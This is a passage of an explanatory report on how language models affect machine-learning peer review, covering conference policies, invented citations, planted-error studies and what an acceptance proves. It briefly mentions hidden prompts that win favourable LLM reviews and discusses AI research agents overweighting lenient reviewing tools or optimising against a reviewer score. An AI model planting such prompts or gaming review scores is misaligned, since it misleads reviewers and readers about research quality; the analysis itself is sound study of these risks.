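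Rejecting papers for AI-written prose also makes acceptance only slightly better evidence that a paper is sound. It may remove many papers that nobody thought through, along with some good ones, but it does not exclude badly reasoned papers that people wrote themselves.

### Do bans teach people to hide?

The three approaches differ in the mistakes they risk and the habits they encourage:

| | ICML reviews | ICLR papers and reviews | NeurIPS position papers |
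|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers looked for | Two planted phrases | Invented references and poor reviews | AI-generated prose |
| They missed | More careful LLM use | Plausible errors | AI-generated ideas in human prose |
| They might wrong | Innocent co-authors | Authors of unusual but real references | Authors whose own style or permitted editing looks like AI |
| People may respond by | Giving up LLMs or hiding them better | Checking what they submit | Writing more themselves or disguising AI text |

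Critics of bans think most people will hide their LLM use. Kim and colleagues cite a commentary in which Giusy Rita Maria La Rosa and Mona Nasser argue that prohibition mainly gives reviewers a reason to conceal it. Some ICML survey respondents called the hidden-phrase test "already obsolete". Others thought unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Jessica makes a similar point about authors, who may work on removing the habits that detectors associate with AI instead of improving the research.

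Employees often hide their use of AI where employers set rules for it. In a survey of 48,340 people that Kim and colleagues cite, about half of employees reported using AI against their organisation's policy, and more than half had hidden their use. But this doesn't show that the rules caused the hiding, since people may also want credit for work that AI did.

Evidence also suggests that bans deter some people. Of the 609 ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned the rules. In the randomised experiment, the ban raised the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written by about 13 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from reviewers under the ban disguising LLM text more carefully, but disguise is unlikely to explain all of it. The ban probably stopped many conscientious reviewers from using LLMs while leaving the most determined ones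 with an advantage over them.

It's too early to know how much the punishments improved compliance. ICML announced them in March 2026, after reviewers had submitted the flagged reviews, so any effect would show up at later conferences. After the 497 rejections, reviewers may obey the rules out of fear, or may just learn what the test looks for.

Some violations are unintentional. Reviewers often work for several conferences, and Kim and colleagues found that the conferences' rules on LLMs vary widely, so a reviewer who follows one conference's rule may break another's. The computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned LLMs in 2026. CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, allowed them only for help with language, while COLM, a conference on language models, relied on disclosure and accountability, as ICLR did.

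The survey also asked people whether they would still support their preferred policy if reviewers didn't fully comply. Of the 723 who answered, 315 said explicitly that they would and 29 that they wouldn't. Some of those 29 wanted a complete ban instead, because they expected any permitted use to grow, while others wanted to allow LLMs and judge only the reviews.

xz-liu, in *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, takes the second position. The author, who reviewed for ICML under the looser rule and uses LLMs, would demote reviewers who repeatedly write bad reviews, whether or not an LLM helped them. This avoids the need to prove who wrote a review. But somebody then has to recognise the bad ones, and that job falls to overloaded area chairs. A fluent LLM review with a false criticism in it could easily get past them.

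Conferences could also give reviewers an approved LLM, which would leave them less reason to hide that they had help. NeurIPS 2026 is running an experiment that randomly assigns volunteers to review without an LLM, with one they can use freely, or with one that guides them through set steps.

### What ICLR requires for 2027

ICLR is keeping its disclosure policy for 2027 and asking for more evidence. Reviewers who use an LLM to write or edit any part of a review must submit the assessment they wrote themselves and everything they typed into the LLM. Authors won't see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check whether the LLM changed the reviewer's opinion. If the first assessment and the final review differ substantially, or if an LLM wrote the first assessment too, ICLR will treat it as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's papers or restrict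 future submissions.

This addresses a weakness of detectors and planted phrases, which can show that an LLM produced some text but not whose judgement the text contains. But it gives honest reviewers extra paperwork, while reviewers who hide their LLM use do none. ICLR suggests that reviewers skip the LLM and submit their original text, since authors would rather read a reviewer's unedited thoughts. A tired reviewer could take that advice or use an LLM without disclosing it.

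ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to include a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. They must disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, helped with proofs or interpreted results. The policy only recommends disclosing whether AI helped draft or edit the paper. NeurIPS did nearly the opposite in its position paper track, where authors could use AI in the research but not to write the paper. ICLR's disclosures are more useful to readers who want to know whether anyone understood the work, but they are harder to enforce because no detector can determine whether a hypothesis came from an LLM.

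## What reviewers miss and how much an acceptance tells

Reviewers would overlook some errors even if every author and reviewer obeyed the rules on LLMs.

### Invented references in accepted papers

GPTZero, which makes one of the detectors that Saha and colleagues tested, also makes a tool that looks for references to works that don't exist. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues describe running it on 4,841 papers, about nine-tenths of those the conference accepted. They confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers, although their table's heading says 53. By either count, about 1% of the papers had at least one invented citation, and three or more reviewers had read each paper.

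Some of these references look wrong at a glance. One names "John Doe and Jane Smith" as its authors, another "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several have identifiers that end in "XXXX". A single paper had 15 of the invented citations, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 66% of the 100 citations as total fabrications and 27% as real works with some details corrupted.

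GPTZero used the analysis to promote its tool, so it had a reason to report a high count. At least one entry could be an ordinary human mistake. It combines the title of one real paper with the authors, year and venue of another, which can happen when someone merges two lines of a bibliography. But the company published each reference with an explanation of what was wrong, so readers can check the list. GPTZero's Alex Cui acknowledges that papers had wrong citations before LLMs and says AI has made them more frequent, but The Decoder notes that he gives no figures.

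An invented citation doesn't make a paper's result false, since researchers may run a careful experiment and then let an LLM fill in the bibliography. GPTZero did not check whether the papers' findings were also invented, which would take much more work. The invented citations are better evidence that reviewers rarely look up references than that the findings are false. They don't show how often reviewers catch invented citations, because GPTZero scanned only accepted papers. If invented citations were just as common in rejected papers, the reviewers' decisions were unrelated to them.

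### One review in 79

Planting an error in a paper tests reviewers more directly, because the experimenters know what there is to find. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified the planted error. They cite an extended version of *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review* (Shah, 2022), a survey by their co-author Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

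Shah's slides on the NeurIPS website describe the design. The researchers created a paper and three variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. They put the errors in the main text, so a reviewer who skipped the appendices could still have found them. The program chairs cooperated, an ethics board approved the experiment, and the 79 reviews came from the conference's own review process sometime between 2022 and 2024.

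If each of a paper's four reviewers had a 1 in 79 (1.3%) chance of noticing an error, at least one would notice it about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for a single reviewer reaches about 7%, which would raise the figure for four reviewers to about 25%. But the interval understates the uncertainty, because all the reviews were of versions of one paper with three different errors. If those errors were unusually hard to see, another 79 reviewers would probably have missed them too. The slides list generalisability as an important limitation.

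As Kim and colleagues note, Shah also found that reviewers who reported more confidence or expertise did not write better reviews. Shah judged quality by fairly objective signs, such as specific feedback and a lack of false claims. So an area chair who gives more weight to the most confident reviewer may be no more likely to learn about an error.

### How language models do on planted errors

Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4 could identify certain flaws that almost every human reviewer had missed. Later tests planted many more errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into a set of ten psychology papers, then tested leading models and two commercial reviewing tools on them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding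 a mistake. Omissions are harder to notice because they leave no wrong sentence in the paper.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell from the results how much work the tools would save. A tool that flagged every sentence would find most errors but leave an area chair with hundreds of flags to check.

Results also depend heavily on the system. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested several systems on 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 61% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 found 53%, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41%. Two openly available reviewers tuned for machine learning found at most 2.3%. They found less than 3% even in machine-learning papers, so a system can evidently learn to write reviews in that field without learning to find errors.

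*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that the models it tested failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. When they did receive the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and found fewer errors.

These rates can't be compared directly with one in 79, because the papers and the errors were different. But if human reviewers usually miss errors of this kind, a model that finds even half of them could help, provided somebody checks what it flags. Kim and colleagues report that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has tested how well several AI reviewers assess soundness and is deploying one.

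### When the graders knew the question

Expert judgement was much more reliable in a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked original authors to grade the results as conference reviewers would. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

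Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

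The graders worked under very different conditions from ordinary reviewers:

| | Typical conference reviewer | Graders in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Varies, and may not cover the topic | Months of work on the same question |
| Time | Perhaps a few hours | Days |
| Code | Seldom has time to check it | Agents wrote a script to reproduce every result |
| Stake in the answer | Usually none | Had their own paper on the question |
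| Knew an AI wrote the paper | Usually not | Yes |

Access to code probably mattered least here, because the faults the graders named are visible in the text. It would matter more for a flaw like the overlap between training and test data that the AI Scientist-v2's developers found in its workshop paper by checking the code. Kirgis and colleagues changed all of these conditions at once, so their study can't show whether the graders' expertise or their extra time made the difference.

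A stake in the answer can also bias a grader. These graders co-wrote the study and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They published the expert reviews so that others can judge them.

The papers were also easy to reject. Both ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS allows nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Because both papers were bad, the study doesn't show whether the graders would have recognised a good one; someone who rejected everything would have got the same result. The study suggests that experts can stop poor work, but two papers are too few to estimate how often they would let it through.

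### What an acceptance is worth

To judge what an acceptance says about soundness, a reader needs to know how often a conference accepts sound papers and how often it accepts unsound ones. The value of an acceptance as evidence is the ratio of these rates:

odds that an accepted paper is sound = odds that a submission is sound × (chance that sound work passes ÷ chance that unsound work passes)

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all submissions are sound and that a conference accepts 35% of the sound ones and 15% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, it accepts 175 sound papers and 75 unsound ones, so an accepted paper is sound with probability 70%. If it accepts 25% of the unsound ones instead, the number of unsound papers accepted rises to 125 and the probability falls to 58%. The other rows of this table, also invented, change different parts of the example:

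| Invented case | Submissions that are sound | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Ratio | Accepted papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 35% | 15% | 2.3 | 70% |
| More unsound papers pass | 50% | 35% | 25% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Half as many places | 50% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 2.3 | 70% |
| Reviewers can't tell them apart | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| More unsound submissions | 30% | 35% | 15% | 2.3 | 50% |

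If a conference halves its places and the acceptance rates for sound and unsound papers fall by the same proportion, an acceptance is no better evidence of soundness, even though the conference looks more prestigious. ICML's 497 desk rejections for reviewers' misconduct probably made little difference to the ratio between those rates, since the penalty did not depend on the papers' quality.

An increase in AI-written papers can make acceptance less informative even if reviewers work as well as before. In the last row, reviewers accept the same share of sound papers and the same share of unsound papers as at the start, but more of the submissions are unsound, so only half of the accepted papers are sound. AI-written papers could also change the ratio between those two acceptance rates if bad writing used to help reviewers spot unsound work and no longer does.

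The planted-error experiment bears on how often unsound work passes, because a flaw that no reviewer notices doesn't lower a paper's chance of acceptance. Suppose that reviewers catch a given flaw 5% of the time and always reject the paper when they do. An otherwise identical sound paper is then only 1.05 times as likely to be accepted, and an acceptance raises the probability that a paper is sound from 50% to about 51%. In practice, acceptance is probably stronger evidence of soundness than this, because researchers who make one serious error often make others that are easier to see.

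When hidden prompts work, they push the ratio towards 1, because Keuper found that they can win favourable ratings for nearly any paper. Repeated submission does the same by giving both kinds of paper more chances to pass. Invented references don't directly measure either rate.

The ratio can fall to 1 without any change in the overall acceptance rate, so the similar rates in the ICML experiment don't rule this out. In the table, the conference accepts 25% of submissions both at the starting point and when reviewers can't tell sound papers from unsound ones.

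Conferences also reject sound papers that reviewers find dull. If unsound papers tend to make more exciting claims, choosing papers for their significance makes acceptance weaker evidence of soundness. Acceptance may still be a useful guide to what is worth reading.

### When a model learns to predict acceptance

Developers of AI research systems need to judge far more papers than experts have time to read, so some use a reviewer model. For the AI Scientist, Sakana AI built one that generates five independent reviews of a paper. An LLM instructed to act as an area chair then combines them into a decision, following the official NeurIPS guidelines.

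The developers compared the automated reviewer's decisions with thousands of human decisions on OpenReview, the website where ICLR publishes its reviews. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on papers that people accepted and papers they rejected, was 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted papers it found with the share of its own acceptances that were right, was higher than the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021. The reviewer also did well on papers published after its training data ended, so its results did not come only from having seen past decisions in training.

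Sakana AI concludes that the automated reviewer is as reliable as human reviewers at scoring new AI papers. But the human standard is low, since those NeurIPS committees disagreed on about half of the accepted papers. Shah argues in his slides that this kind of test has a more basic problem, because past scores are subjective and biased and may not measure what peer review is supposed to achieve.

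The invented example shows how an automated reviewer's approval can be weaker evidence of soundness than the committee's. Suppose the committee accepts 35% of sound papers and 15% of unsound ones. Suppose also that the automated reviewer accepts 69% of the papers the committee accepts and 31% of those it rejects, and that its disagreements with the committee are unrelated to soundness. It will then accept about 44% of sound papers and 37% of unsound ones. Starting from even odds, its approval raises the probability that a paper is sound to only about 55%, compared with 70% for the committee's approval. A model might do better by noticing errors the committee missed, but a test that scores it on agreement with the committee would count those catches as mistakes.

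Agreement with past decisions is even weaker evidence once somebody uses the reviewer's score as a target. The papers in Sakana AI's test came from people who weren't writing for this reviewer. When a system writes many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects for both real quality and the reviewer's errors. If the reviewer passed bad drafts 31% of the time and each draft were an independent attempt, a system that wrote five bad drafts would get at least one passed about 84% of the time. Drafts of the same paper aren't fully independent, so the actual chance would be lower. But training on the score could do more damage, because the system would learn which flaws the reviewer consistently misses.

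Sakana AI used the automated reviewer to compare papers by older and newer models, which is less likely to distort the score than training models to raise it. But newer models also write more fluently, so some of the rise in scores it found could come from better prose. Experts could test this by checking the code behind a sample of papers at each score. If higher-scoring papers had at least as many serious errors as lower-scoring ones, the score would not be measuring soundness.

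Kirgis and colleagues offer some evidence that aiming at a score doesn't always make the score misleading. Their agents revised papers through about fifteen rounds of AI self-review without getting an acceptance, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to improve their scores. The AI reviews raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But they listed the most damaging ones among many minor points, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

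The agents also had access to outside reviewing tools. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent under pressure to succeed could choose whichever tool rates its paper highest. No one trained these agents to raise their review scores, so the study doesn't show what effect such training would have.

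### Checks that don't depend on a reader's impression

Some checks don't depend on how well a paper is written, and the easiest is to check its arithmetic. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked the reported results of 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program have faults, and found demonstrable errors in 22. Seven had statistical errors and 16 had inconsistent confusion matrices, with one paper in both groups.

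A confusion matrix counts a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions for each class. Suppose a paper's matrix shows that 40 of 200 files are faulty and that the classifier flagged 25 files, 20 of them faulty. The classifier wrongly flagged five good files and missed 20 faulty ones, so it was right about 175 files, or 87.5%. If the paper reports 93% accuracy, at least one of its numbers must be wrong. Software can check this arithmetic with very little computation when papers report enough numbers, but it can't assess whether the experiment was well designed.

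Rerunning a paper's code can show that it doesn't produce the reported numbers. The cost varies widely with the experiment. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study used hundreds of GPU hours, each an hour of work by one of the processors that train neural networks. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, rerunning 300 hours of experiments would cost $600. Doing this for all 5,290 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost about $3.2 million, before paying anyone to fix code that doesn't run. AI agents could do part of that work, since Kirgis and colleagues report that agents are now far better at reproducing published research than they were two years ago.

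Rerunning a paper's code can reproduce its results without exposing a mistake in them. The AI Scientist's workshop paper would probably have passed a rerun, because the same code would have created much the same overlap between its training and test data. To find the overlap, somebody would have to inspect the code or test for it.

In an independent replication, another team writes its own code or collects its own data, so it is less likely to repeat the original error. This is the most informative check for experimental work, but usually the slowest, since it can take nearly as long as the original research. A failed replication doesn't prove the original paper wrong, because the second team may have made the mistake. Conferences could replicate a random sample of accepted papers. Most papers would remain unchecked, but the sample would give an estimate of how many accepted papers are sound,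 which no conference now has.

In mathematics, authors can write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. Good prose and hidden prompts don't affect the program. Running it usually takes little compute, but translating an ordinary proof into Lean has traditionally taken specialists a long time. A person must also confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper, because the program can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Formal proof can't check a claim about how well a model works on real data.

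Since conferences can't check everything before a deadline, *Position* proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish corrections to earlier papers. It argues that reforming review enough to keep out flawed work is probably impractical, because of reviewers' incentives and institutions' trust in the current system. A refutations track would focus effort on papers that people care enough about to check. But it wouldn't help readers who rely on a flawed paper before anyone refutes it, and most papers would probably never receive a critique.
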